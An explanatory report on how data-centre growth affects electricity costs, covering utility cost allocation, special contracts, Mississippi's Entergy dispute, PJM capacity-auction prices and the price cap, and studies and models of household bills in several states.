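State commissions adopted many of their allocation formulas when growth came from numerous homes and businesses spread over a utility's territory. Sharing the cost of expansion made sense then, because nobody could easily tell which new customer had caused it. A single data centre, by contrast, may be the only reason for a new line.

In July 2024 Virginia's largest utility applied to build a $23 million project to serve a data centre. The commission's staff concluded that without the data centre the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time". Martin and Peskoe report that under the existing formula, households would nevertheless have paid about half of the cost and other existing customers the rest. Virginia's commission has since ordered the direct assignment of some transmission costs, according to Utility Dive's *Microsoft could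 challenge data center cost allocation* (2026). In September Microsoft was keeping open the option to appeal.

Direct assignment works best for local equipment. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports an expert's view that local projects are fairly easy to trace to one data centre, while it is harder to tell who benefits from regional upgrades. A separate rate class for data centres helps a commission see what they cost, but they can still pay too little, as the data centre in the worked example did despite having its own class. More precise cost allocation can also be more complex. *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases* (Howland, 2026) reports that Joseph Sullivan, the vice chair of Minnesota's commission, worries about overly complex cost allocation for data centres. A formula that only the utility's own analysts can follow would make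 it harder for anyone else to find a cost shift.

### Capacity for customers who never arrive

If the utility in the example builds capacity for a data centre that never opens, it avoids the fuel cost but still pays the $36 million a year for capacity. Existing customers then pay an average of 10.36 cents, more than in any of the cases where the data centre opens.

Utilities may overestimate demand. Martin and Peskoe note that a developer in a hurry may ask several utilities for power, so the same data centre appears in more than one forecast. In Texas, the utility Oncor announced 82 gigawatts of potential data-centre demand, about as much as the state's whole market used at its 2024 peak. Investors also like high forecasts, because a utility earns its return on what it builds. Indiana Michigan Power expects data centres to raise its peak from 2,800 megawatts to 7,000. If it built for that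 growth and a third of the additional 4,200 megawatts never appeared, the unused capacity would equal half its present peak. Minimum charges and exit fees can move much of this risk to the developer if the developer signs before construction starts.

### The time between rate cases

Sales and costs keep changing after a commission sets rates, and the delay before the commission adjusts them is called regulatory lag. If costs grow faster than sales, the utility's shareholders absorb the difference until the next rate case, which gives managers a reason to control spending. If sales grow faster, the utility keeps the extra revenue unless the commission has arranged for refunds.

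A utility can also build the lag into its request by combining old, lower sales figures with updated costs. Edward Burgess of Current Energy Group argues that some utilities do this to try to "lock in" higher rates (Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*). In the example, the utility would divide the full $1.06 billion of costs, including those of serving the data centre, by the 10 TWh it sold before the data centre opened. Existing customers would then pay an average of 10.6 cents per kWh. Their payments would cover the whole revenue requirement, so the data centre's $52.8 million a year would be a surplus for the utility until the next rate case.

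In this case, other customers lose even though the data centre pays its bill, and raising the data centre's rate would only add to the utility's surplus. The commission can fix this by using costs and sales from the same period when setting rates, or by requiring the utility to return the surplus. Burgess' argument also explains why a fall in the average cost of supply may take years to lower household bills.

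PowerLines (2026) also argues that growing demand could lower prices for everyone by spreading fixed costs over more customers, but that regulation hinders this by rewarding capital spending rather than efficient operation. Over the last five years, commissions have approved an average of 64% of the dollar value of the rate increases utilities requested, up from 52% over the previous 20 years. This suggests that customers cannot count on a commission to cut a request by half, though it does not prove that commissions have become lenient, since utilities' costs have also risen.

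### Special contracts

Some very large customers negotiate a special contract with the utility instead of paying a published rate. The commission usually has to approve the contract. The practice is much older than AI data centres. Rosenberg (1992) surveyed state commissions about it and warned that pricing for individual customers put pressure on the tradition of averaging costs, which had helped make universal service attainable.

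A discount for a large customer can be reasonable if the utility has spare capacity and the price still exceeds the extra cost of serving that customer. If the price is lower than that cost, the utility will try to recover the shortfall from its other customers.

Martin and Peskoe, of Harvard's law school, reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centres and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few outside parties took part, partly because commissions readily agreed to keep the terms confidential and partly because a household's stake in any one contract is small and indirect. Often the commission had only the utility's own estimate of the cost of serving the data centre. Experts disagree about whether such an estimate should use average or marginal costs, and short-term or long-term ones. If a utility uses one measure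 for the contract and another for its general rates, there may be costs that neither the contract nor the rates cover.

Their clearest evidence of intent comes from an antitrust case against Duke Energy that did not involve data centres. A new power company was competing with Duke to supply small non-profit utilities, and Duke offered one of its larger customers a new contract with a $325 million discount. Internal documents showed that Duke planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. The documents became public only because the competitor sued.

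The study shows that utilities have the motive and opportunity to shift costs, and that commissions often don't look closely. It does not measure how much of their costs data centres have shifted to other customers, largely because of the secrecy it criticises. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data centre could also overpay under a special contract, if a utility wanted to lower everyone else's rates at the expense of one rich customer. They think this is unlikely, because it would put off new data centres.

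States vary in how strictly they review these contracts. Kentucky's commission allows discounts only when the utility has spare generating capacity. A discount can last no more than five years and no more than half the contract's length, and the price must exceed the marginal cost of serving the customer. The commission used these rules to reject a contract with a cryptocurrency company because it did not believe the utility's forecasts of market and transmission prices. Kansas law lets regulators approve a special rate if it is in the state's interest, for reasons that include jobs and tax revenue.

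### The dispute in Mississippi

Mississippi went further in January 2024, when it passed a law to attract Amazon's data centres. *In the Dark* (Glaser Schoff, Havumaki and Whited, 2026), a study for two environmental groups, reports that the law lets a utility agree a price with a large data-centre customer without the commission's approval, on confidential terms. The commission cannot change the agreement while it lasts, or later divide the costs in a way that conflicts with it. The utility, Entergy Mississippi, can start charging customers for the related power plants during construction, and the usual 4% cap on annual rate increases does not apply to these costs.

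Entergy plans to spend about $3.9 billion, equal to 84% of its current rate base, on three gas plants and two solar farms linked to data-centre demand. From public filings, Glaser Schoff and colleagues estimate that households had paid about $38 million towards such investments by March 2026 and would have paid $74 million by the end of the year. Earthjustice's *Data Centers Could Already Be Costing Utility Customers ~$11/mo. in One State* puts the effect at up to $10.60 a month for an average household. That is nearly 7% of the 2024 average monthly bill, which News From The States reported as $157.

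These estimates are consistent. An extra $36 million over the last nine months of the year is $4 million a month, or $10.60 each from about 377,000 households, which is plausible given that Entergy has some 459,000 customers of all kinds. But the estimates count only what households pay towards the new plants and leave out whatever the data centres contribute, which Glaser Schoff and colleagues acknowledge could offset some or all of the cost.

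Entergy replies that its customers are "benefiting from" data centres and not "subsidizing" them, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Entergy says Amazon data centers will help Mississippians save on power*. The company says revenue from data centres was a primary reason customers avoided an increase of $4.87 a month in July 2026, and it projects savings of more than $2 billion over two decades (Entergy). Most of the projected savings come from building plants before materials become more expensive and from modern plants using less fuel. Its chief executive, Fisackerly, adds that the company requires prepayments, multiyear contracts and financial safeguards. Some public evidence supports this. In 2025 the commission noted that one or more customers were making payments under a confidential contract towards the cost of serving them, and it kept those payments out of the rate base.

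The two sides also describe the commission's powers differently. The City of Brandon's *entergy's role* (2026) summarises Entergy's position as being that the commission retains "full rate authority" and that independent auditors review every project. The commission does still set other customers' rates, and it can review whether the utility spent money prudently. But the power that matters most here is the power to move costs from households to Amazon if the contract turns out to be too generous, and Glaser Schoff and colleagues say the commission does not have it under the law.

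Both the $10.60 and the $4.87 could be correct, because neither is the net effect of the data centres. Calculating the net effect would require the contract price and a realistic estimate of what Entergy would have built without Amazon. Entergy says it has to replace 50-year-old power plants. If it would have built the same three gas plants a few years later, households are mostly paying for their own future supply, and the data centres should bear the cost of starting early. If it would have built only one, most of the $3.9 billion is a cost of serving data centres, and assuming that Entergy would have spent it anyway will produce savings that do not exist. Entergy has not published the calculations behind its forecast. It has both the contract and the construction plans, so it is reasonable to expect the company to prove its case.

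## How data-centre demand raises the price of power capacity

Entergy's customers in Mississippi are paying for power plants the company is building, whereas customers in PJM's territory are mostly paying more for existing plants. The price of capacity in PJM's territory rose from $28.92 per megawatt (MW) per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and it has been at least $325 in every auction since.

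PJM pays power plants for capacity, which is a promise to be available at future peaks, separately from the electricity they generate. A factory can also sell capacity by agreeing to use less electricity at those peaks. Texas has no capacity auction, so a shortage there raises energy prices instead.

### From a demand forecast to a price

PJM normally holds its main capacity auction three years before the year it covers. Delays have shortened that gap, and the July 2026 auction took place about 23 months ahead, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

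PJM starts by forecasting peak demand. Local utilities tell it which large data centres they expect, and it adds those that its ordinary forecast has missed. It then adds a reserve for extreme weather and breakdowns, so that the system should run short of power on only about one day in ten years. PJM calculates the reserve by simulating 40,300 years of weather, demand and plant failures, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. For 2028/29, the reserve was 20% of peak demand.

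Some plants are more dependable than others, so PJM credits each type with only part of its rated output. A 100 MW battery that lasts eight hours counted as 70 MW in the 2027/28 auction. PJM buys capacity in these accredited megawatts.

Most customers never see wholesale prices and have no way to say what they would pay to avoid a blackout. PJM therefore draws a demand curve for them, which FERC has to approve. On the standard curve, the price is at its maximum when supply is 99% of the requirement or less, then falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. PJM derives the maximum from the cost of a new gas plant.

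Plant owners then submit offers. Nearly all existing plants must take part, and PJM limits their offers to roughly the cost of staying open minus expected earnings from selling energy. It sets this limit because the market fails a competition test, which measures whether there would still be enough capacity without a given supplier and the two largest others. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted plant receives the same price, even if its owner offered less. Load-serving entities pay that price for their customers' share of the required capacity and pass the cost on.

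### Why a small shortage costs so much

Suppose the requirement is 150,000 MW, the maximum price is $500 per MW-day and the available plants total 152,250 MW. That is 101.5% of the requirement, so the price is $250. Utilities then add data centres to the forecast, which raises the requirement by 1.5% to 152,250 MW. The same plants now cover exactly 100% of it, and the price on the curve rises to $400.

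The annual cost of capacity rises from $13.9 billion to $22.2 billion. The data centres pay about $330 million of the new total, at the same price per megawatt as everybody else. Existing customers pay about $8 billion more than before and have a slightly smaller reserve. Unlike in the earlier example of a wholesale energy market, the higher price brings no additional plants into use, at least at first, so almost all the extra money is a transfer to the owners of plants that would have been there anyway.

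In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity, so each $10 increase in the price per MW-day adds about $505 million a year. The annual cost of one kilowatt of capacity has risen from about $11 in 2024/25 to about $119.

| Year (June to May) | Price per MW-day | Capacity bought | Price × quantity | Reserve margin (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 147,479 MW | $2.2bn | 20.4% (17.7%) |
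| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 135,684 MW | $14.7bn | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 134,205 MW | $16.1bn | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 134,478 MW | $16.4bn | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 138,318 MW | $16.4bn | 14.7% (20.0%) |

The price rose ninefold in 2025/26 even though the reserve was still above its target. The curve is so steep that losing the comfortable surplus was enough to cause this rise. However, the first two rows are not fully comparable. Some areas paid more than $28.92 in 2024/25. For 2025/26, PJM also changed its accreditation rules, and the Virginia utility Dominion rejoined the auction after meeting its capacity needs outside it.

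### The market monitor's estimates

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of the cost is due to data centres by rerunning each auction without them. It removes existing and forecast data-centre load from the demand forecast, leaves supply unchanged, and compares the result with the actual one. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the July 2026 auction. Over four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion.

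News stories and official reports give very different percentages for the same auction results because some divide the cost attributed to data centres by the total cost, while others divide it by what the auction would have cost without them.

| Year | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share of the total | Increase over the cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn | 64% | 174% |
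| 2026/27 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn | 45% | 82% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn | 40% | 66% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4bn | $6.3bn | 38% | 62% |
| All four | $63.6bn | $29.4bn | 46% | 86% |

Data centres' effect on the cost of power can be given as a share of the total cost or as an increase over the cost without that effect, and even specialists mix up the two. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total wholesale cost of power in the first seven months of 2026 at $116.53 per megawatt-hour, or $106.05 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. Its slides describe the $10.48 difference as a 9.0% increase, but 9.0% is the share of the total cost, and the increase is 9.9%.

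These slides also show that wholesale power cost $36.96 more per megawatt-hour than in the same months of 2025, and that capacity accounted for about 30% of that rise. Most of the rest came from energy prices, which rose sharply during a severe winter storm in January. Data centres probably raised energy prices too, but the $10.48 does not include that effect.

A negotiated cap has held down the actual price since 2026/27, and the same agreement set a minimum price of about $175, which can hold up the price when the auction is rerun without data centres. Because these limits can narrow the gap between the two prices, the decline from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion does not mean that data centres are having less effect. According to Lahvis and colleagues, data centres would have raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by 278% without the cap, and the cost of the next auction by 283%. Monitoring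 Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts the uncapped totals at $19.3 billion and $26.3 billion. These figures imply that data centres would have added about $14 billion and $19 billion, instead of the $7.3 billion and $6.5 billion in the table.

### Paying for data centres that do not exist yet

The monitor's totals combine data centres that are already running with those that exist only in the forecast, so unbuilt sites account for only part of the $6.3 billion. PJM's figures allow a rough estimate of how much capacity the unbuilt sites required. PJM forecast a peak of about 156,400 MW for the summer of 2026, and the requirement for 2028/29 corresponds to a peak of about 166,000 MW. It attributes roughly 30,000 of the 32,000 MW of growth it expects between 2024 and 2030 to data centres. If the same proportion holds for these two years, about 9,000 MW of the forecast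 peak came from data-centre load that did not yet exist.

That adds about 8,400 MW to the accredited capacity PJM needs. The auction fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, so there would probably have been no shortfall without the expected new data centres. Customers will start paying the auction price in June 2028, whether or not all of those sites have opened. However, PJM holds smaller auctions before then to adjust for changes in the forecast.

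These forecasts have been both too low and too high. In the summer of 2025, large new loads exceeded their forecasts by 14% in the Chicago area and by 12% in Dominion's territory. Two other areas fell short, by 12% and 2%, and in three more none of the expected load appeared. In 2010, PJM warned that New Jersey might face blackouts within two or three years, but its forecast had not fully accounted for the recession. The danger passed after the forecast was revised and new transmission lines were planned. PJM has since tightened its rules for counting large new sites.

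### Weaknesses in the estimate

The $6.3 billion difference between the two auction totals overstates the extra amount that other customers pay, because data centres buy capacity too. If data centres made up a tenth of the load, they would pay about $1.6 billion of the $16.4 billion, and other customers' costs would have risen by about $4.7 billion.

Many buyers are also partly protected from increases in the auction price. PJM points out that the $16.4 billion is not what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have contracts at an agreed price. When the auction price rises, a utility with its own plants pays more for capacity but also earns more from selling it. New Jersey's customers have little of this protection because their suppliers buy almost all their capacity through the auction.

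Holding supply fixed is reasonable for a single auction, since nobody can build a gas plant in 23 months, but it is less realistic over four. Without the expected growth in data centres, prices would have stayed lower and some owners would have closed old plants. The 2024/25 price was too low to cover the annual cost of keeping most types of plant open, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Those closures would eventually have pushed the price up again, so customers would have paid part of the $29.4 billion later anyway.

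Other changes may also have contributed to the increase. PJM gave gas plants less credit after many of them failed in a winter storm in 2022, coal plants have been retiring, and new projects have waited years for permission to connect. Because the demand curve is steep, undoing any one of these changes could have lowered the price a great deal. If the auction were rerun without each cause in turn, the shares of the increase attributed to them might therefore add up to well over 100%. The monitor's result is good evidence that prices would have been far lower without data centres, but it does not show that the other causes were unimportant.

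Monitoring Analytics acknowledges that data centres did not cause the whole rise in capacity costs. RTO Insider quotes it as saying that supply might eventually have become tight relative to demand anyway, but slowly enough for the market to react. This is a fairly strong argument, because even if plant closures and changes in accreditation had eventually produced the same shortage, investors would have had more time to build. PJM blames the 2027/28 shortfall on a surge in data-centre load that coincided with supply-chain problems.

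### What New Jersey's investigation found

In August 2025, New Jersey's legislature asked the state's regulator to investigate whether the auction was securing enough capacity at the lowest cost. A year later, Lahvis and colleagues concluded that it was not, and that data centres were the main reason. Including data-centre demand in the 2026/27 auction raised the cost by 82.1% but increased the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

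The investigation found that investors could not respond quickly to high prices. New gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to grid-connection agreement. Three manufacturers make most large gas turbines, and all have long order books. A new combined-cycle plant (the more efficient type, which reuses its exhaust heat) may take five years or more to deliver, and its estimated cost has risen from $1,100–$1,450 per kilowatt to about $3,000. PJM also promises a price for only one year at a time, but a plant takes decades to earn back its cost.

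New Jersey's regulator raised the last of these objections in 2006, when the auction was new, arguing that prices that changed every year would be too uncertain to finance new plants. In 2011 the state passed a law to give developers 15-year contracts at fixed prices for 2,000 MW of new capacity. Federal courts struck down the law because the contracts replaced the auction price, which only FERC may regulate. The Supreme Court rejected a similar programme in Maryland in 2016. States can still support new plants, but they can't make the payment depend on success in the auction.

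Lahvis and colleagues think longer contracts may be necessary, but they warn that these contracts move risk from investors to customers, and they want data centres to bear that risk. If demand fell short of the forecast, households could be paying for unnecessary plants for 15 years.

### Who receives the extra money

New plants and expansions of existing ones supplied 525 MW, or about 0.4%, of the capacity PJM bought in July 2026. At $325 per MW-day, their owners earn about $62 million a year out of total capacity payments of $16.4 billion. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the environmental group NRDC that only 7% of the $163 billion in capacity payments projected through 2033 would support new supply.

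Some of the rest keeps open old plants that would otherwise close, so it is not all windfall. But the 2025/26 price was already high enough to keep most existing plants open, and prices have risen since. Owners keep the profit from plants that depend mainly on market revenue, and these plants supplied about 82% of the capacity in the three auctions up to 2027/28.

PJM could pay each plant only what its owner asked for. Critics of the single price favour this because old plants would no longer receive a price meant to attract new ones. However, owners would stop offering at cost and instead try to guess the highest price PJM would accept. Large companies would probably guess better than small ones, and the saving could be much smaller than it looks.

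Most of the increase is therefore a pecuniary effect, a transfer from customers to the owners of existing plants. The shortfall itself, however, creates a technological externality. PJM expects a reserve of 14.7% in 2028/29 instead of 20%, which it says means "a greater level of risk", though not necessarily blackouts (PJM, 2026). When PJM has to cut off customers, it has traditionally chosen areas by the physical needs of the grid, whatever kind of customer is there, so a household next to a new data centre shares the higher risk of losing power.

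Monitoring Analytics also judged that the results of the three auctions up to 2027/28 were not competitive, so part of the transfer may be due to sellers' market power.

### The price cap

In December 2024 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC that the maximum auction price was unjust and unreasonable. PJM agreed to a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions. FERC approved the agreement in April 2025 and, a year later, an extension to 2029/30.

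The monitor estimates that the cap saved $3.2 billion in the 2026/27 auction and $9.9 billion in the next. In PJM's simulation of the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price is $554.72, or $776.69 around Chicago, and the total cost is $13.3 billion higher. The savings from the three auctions total about $26 billion. These are savings on the auction totals, so buyers with their own plants or fixed-price contracts benefit less.

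Opponents of the cap argue that prices need to rise during a shortage. PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment, and describes a "credibility trap" in which high prices provoke political intervention, investors stop trusting future prices, and the shortage continues. When PJM simulated one auction without the cap, it bought only 77 MW more capacity, which suggests that the immediate loss was small. But PJM had to use offers that owners made knowing the cap was in place, and it could not include plants that developers might have proposed without one.

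Brattle, a consulting firm that advises PJM, estimated that investors who expected high prices to be temporary would need $633 to $3,040 per MW-day to build for 2028/29. Even the uncapped price would have been too low for them. Brattle also argues that a cap should rise when building costs and demand have gone up, but not to compensate for barriers that stop companies from building. In PJM, costs and demand have risen, but there are also barriers to building. The evidence favours a temporary cap, because without one households would have paid a great deal for very little new supply. The argument weakens with every extension, because investors have more reason to expect another.

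The cap of $325 per MW-day applies to data centres as well as households, and it may be less than the cost of the capacity that data centres require. PJM estimated that a new gas plant would need between $663 and $813 per MW-day in its first year, before subtracting its income from energy sales. Brattle's estimates after subtracting that income range from below $200 to more than $500. If the actual figure is near the top of that range, a data centre that pays the capped price does not cover the cost it adds. Retail rates set at average cost have the same problem. Bowring's proposal to buy capacity for data centres separately would avoid this, because the price they pay could rise without raising everyone else's.

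## What studies find about household electricity bills

A higher capacity price raises one part of a household's bill, but data centres can lower other parts by paying towards the fixed cost of wires and power plants. Studies of past prices suggest that in most of the United States these effects roughly cancelled out until 2024, or left households slightly better off. Models of the next few years, most of which cover Texas, predict that households will pay more.

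### States where demand grew

The average American electricity price rose by 23% between 2019 and 2024, about as fast as prices in general. Adjusted for inflation, it fell in 31 states and rose in 17. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) examines what distinguished the states where prices rose from those where they fell. The team works at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory.

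They used a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is linked to the change in price while allowing for the others. The factors included growth in demand, rooftop solar, state requirements for renewable energy and exposure to gas prices. They adjusted separately for California, where wildfire costs pushed prices up much faster than anywhere else. Between 2019 and 2024, 10% more growth in demand was linked to a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower. The link was negative in all five of the five-year periods they tested, but statistically significant in only three.

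Their explanation is that utilities had to spend heavily on replacing and repairing old wires anyway, and where sales grew, that cost was spread over more kilowatt-hours.

The study has only 48 observations, one for each state outside Alaska and Hawaii, and it measures growth in total demand, not demand from data centres alone. It also uses the average price over all customers, which can fall even if nobody's price changes. Suppose households buy half of a state's electricity at 17 cents per kWh and businesses buy the other half at 11, for an average of 14. If businesses then use enough extra power to raise total demand by 10%, the average falls to about 13.7 cents, a drop nearly half as large as the study's 0.6 cents. Commercial customers led the growth in this period, and when Wiser and colleagues looked at household prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

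Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the data to 2025. Utility Dive (2026) reports that real prices rose by 2.6% that year, to 3% above their 2019 level. According to Beer and colleagues, the update found the same link between growing demand and falling prices in most of the country, except PJM's territory. On a slide in *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group note that a large data-centre presence does not seem to change the pattern, but warn that the past "may not be a prelude".

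### Using old highway plans to isolate cause and effect

Even a reliable link between growth and low prices would not show which caused the other. Developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, which would make data centres appear to lower prices even if they didn't. Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centres go but has no other connection with electricity prices.

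Their instrument is the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables usually follow the interstates, and data centres need fibre. The planners knew nothing about data centres or today's electricity prices. Suppose that, among otherwise similar states, those with more planned highway had 20% more data-centre capacity and 0.7% lower household electricity prices. If highways affect prices only through data centres, the extra capacity must have caused the 0.7% fall, or about 0.35% for each 10%.

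This is roughly what they found. Using data on 48 states from 2015 to 2024, they estimate that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4%. Two of them work at EPRI, a research institute funded mainly by electric utilities, and the third at Watershed, a climate-software company. The size of the effect varies a great deal with the method:

| Method | Change in household price when capacity doubles | 95% range |
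|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, changes within each state | –0.3% | not given |
| Ordinary regression, comparison within regions | –0.1% | not given |
| Highway instrument, 2015–2024 | –3.5% | –12.1% to –1.4% |
| Highway instrument, 2019–2024 | –1.7% | –3.4% to –0.6% |
| Highway instrument, year-to-year changes | 0.0% | –0.2% to +0.2% |

An instrument is only useful if it predicts data-centre capacity well. The first-stage F statistic measures this, and by a common rule of thumb a value under 10 means the instrument is weak. Here it is 7.8 for the main estimate and 21.6 for 2019 to 2024. Ordinary margins of error are misleading when an instrument is weak, so Watten and colleagues calculated ranges that remain valid however weak it is. Those ranges exclude a price rise, so the low F statistic does not invalidate the result. It mainly explains why the range for the full period is so wide.

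The valid ranges still depend on the assumption that highways affect electricity prices only through data centres, which nobody can test directly. Watten and colleagues control for each state's population and economic output, the most obvious other ways highways could affect prices. But interstates also attract warehouses and factories, which buy electricity and help pay for the grid. The regression leaves out commercial and industrial sales because they include the data centres' own purchases. States with the same output can have very different amounts of energy-intensive industry, so some of the savings attributed to data centres may come from other businesses. States with more highway per person are also likely to be large and sparsely populated, which affects the cost of power lines and the land available for wind farms.

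A weak instrument makes this problem worse. The estimate is the effect of highways on prices divided by their effect on data-centre capacity. If highways have little effect on capacity, even a slight direct effect of highways on prices becomes a large apparent effect of data centres.

Another reason for caution is that the main estimate is more than ten times as large as the estimate from either ordinary regression. If the main estimate is right, data centres must have tended to open where prices were going to rise for other reasons, so the ordinary regressions missed most of the saving. Watten and colleagues suggest this could happen because utilities that can connect customers quickly may also have higher costs. A more natural guess is that developers look for cheap power, which would make the ordinary regressions exaggerate the saving.

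The highway plan never changes, so the method can only compare states with each other, which it does within 16 regions. It compares Virginia with North and South Carolina. Texas, California, Florida and New York are each their own region, so they contribute very little to the estimate, although Texas matters more than almost any other state for the future of data centres.

Watten and colleagues also say that data centres lowered the average customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. They get this figure by applying the estimate for 2015 to 2024 to the growth in capacity since 2019. Their estimate for the later period, which uses the stronger instrument, implies a reduction of about 2.7%, or roughly half a cent per kWh at the 2025 average household price of 17.30 cents. They interpret the zero effect on year-to-year changes as a sign that savings take time to arrive. This is plausible because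 rate cases are slow, but they would also find zero if data centres had no effect on rates.

The study is fairly good evidence that data centres did not raise household electricity prices much in the average state before 2025, but much weaker evidence that they lowered prices by any particular amount.

### Price rises in counties with new data centres

A statewide average can hide what happens near a new data centre. In a 2026 working paper, *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry*, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of the Georgia Institute of Technology looked at counties instead, using data from 2010 to 2024. They measured how much prices changed from three years before a county's first data centre opened to three years after, then compared that with the change over the same years in counties without one.

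Beer and colleagues report that electricity prices rose by about 5.0% overall where the utility served few other counties. Household and commercial prices each rose by 3.6%, and industrial prices by 6.6%. At today's average price, the household increase is about 0.6 cents per kWh. Where the utility covered many counties, the estimates were weaker or not statistically significant. Yue and Zeng attribute this to measurement, since a large utility spreads its costs well beyond the county where the data centre stands.

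The method removes the effect of anything that raises prices in every county at once, but data centres may have chosen counties that were already growing faster than others, and that growth could have raised prices anyway. The median data centre in the study drew only 10 megawatts, and the clear results come from small utilities, for which one new substation can be a large expense. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low for a modern campus of several hundred megawatts on a big utility's network.

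### The industry-funded review

The Data Center Coalition paid for a review by Beer and colleagues at the consulting firm E3, and read it before publication. The review covers 11 studies, including several already described here, and concludes that there is "no evidence" that other customers have subsidised data centres in the past. It attributes rising rates mostly to inflation, unstable gas prices, wildfire protection, and replacing and modernising old equipment.

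That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because few people have looked for a subsidy with data good enough to find one. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that few studies exist and that many of them show only correlation. One of the 11, by the consulting firm Bates White, plots each state's growth in demand against its price increase. Texas and Virginia had the most growth and some of the smallest price increases, while demand fell in California and New York and prices there rose most. But the plot doesn't account for wildfires or other differences between the states. Two other studies that the review relies on are E3's own work, and Amazon paid for one of them.

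The review is less favourable to the industry on PJM. E3 attributes about half of the jump in capacity prices between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growth in demand, mainly from data centres, and the other half to changes in market rules and plant closures. E3's estimate of the effect of demand growth is lower than the market monitor's, but it still makes data centres a leading cause.

The review also includes some utilities' own estimates of savings. Pacific Gas & Electric in California estimates that each gigawatt of new demand can lower bills by 1%. This is plausible for a company with very high fixed costs and enough spare capacity, but the forecast comes from a company that wants to attract these customers.

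### Models of Texas

Researchers have to model what happens when a region adds more data centres than its existing power plants can supply, because they can't learn this from past prices. Texas is a natural choice because it has its own electricity market, which serves most of the state's customers, and a very long list of proposed data centres.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 data-centre projects in Texas, with a total capacity of 38.9 gigawatts (GW), at their reported locations. The researchers work at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal laboratory, and the Department of Energy funded the laboratory's share of the work. They used one model of the Texas grid to find the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and transmission lines for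 2030, and to calculate wholesale prices with and without the data centres. They used a second, more detailed model to identify lines and transformers that the new demand would overload, including when any single piece of equipment fails, and estimated the cost of strengthening them. They then divided this cost among customers in proportion to their demand at the peak of each of the four summer months, which is close to the rule Texas uses.

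With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, and the grid needs $32.4 billion of reinforcement. Together these add 1.64 cents per kWh to a household's electricity costs, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. The higher wholesale price accounts for 68% of the increase.

| Case | Wholesale price | Transmission charge | Total, cents per kWh |
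|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| New gas plants also beside data centres | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| As in the first case, but data centres pay no share of the new transmission | 1.12 | 0.75 | 1.87 |

Putting gas plants beside the data centres helps mainly by lowering the wholesale price. It saves much less on transmission, because the grid must still work when a line fails. Leaving data centres out of the group that shares the new transmission cost moves more of that cost to existing customers and does not affect the wholesale price.

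Zhou and colleagues assume that companies build every announced project and run it at 90% of capacity. That is optimistic about the industry, but the wholesale component is still 0.67 cents if companies build only a quarter of the projects, compared with 1.12 cents if they build them all. This is because, in the model, once the system runs out of spare capacity, prices have to rise enough to pay for a new plant, whether Texas needs ten new plants or forty.

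Other assumptions change the estimate more. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model uses. Under a rule closer to the one Texas uses for pricing shortages, the wholesale component alone falls to 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but rises to between 2.34 and 2.89 cents with weather from the four previous years. The main estimate assumes a customer who uses the same amount of power in every hour. Weighting prices by when existing customers use electricity raises the wholesale component to 1.53 cents.

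The simulations cover only May to October and leave out winter, when Texas had its worst blackout. They also assume data centres cannot cut their use when power is scarce. The two models also have very different transmission costs. New lines cost $140 million a year in the first, while the necessary reinforcement costs $2.7 billion in the second. With the higher figure, the first model might have placed plants closer to the data centres. The results are most useful for showing how costs reach households and which choices change those costs. The 1.64-cent figure is a very uncertain forecast of a bill in 2030.

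Zhou and colleagues cite a US Energy Information Administration projection that data-centre growth could raise Texas wholesale prices by nearly 80% by 2027 in a high-demand case. Their own model projects a 43% increase for 2030. The two projections differ in many ways, but a larger short-run increase makes sense because companies can't build many power plants by 2027, whereas the 2030 model assumes they build everything worth building.

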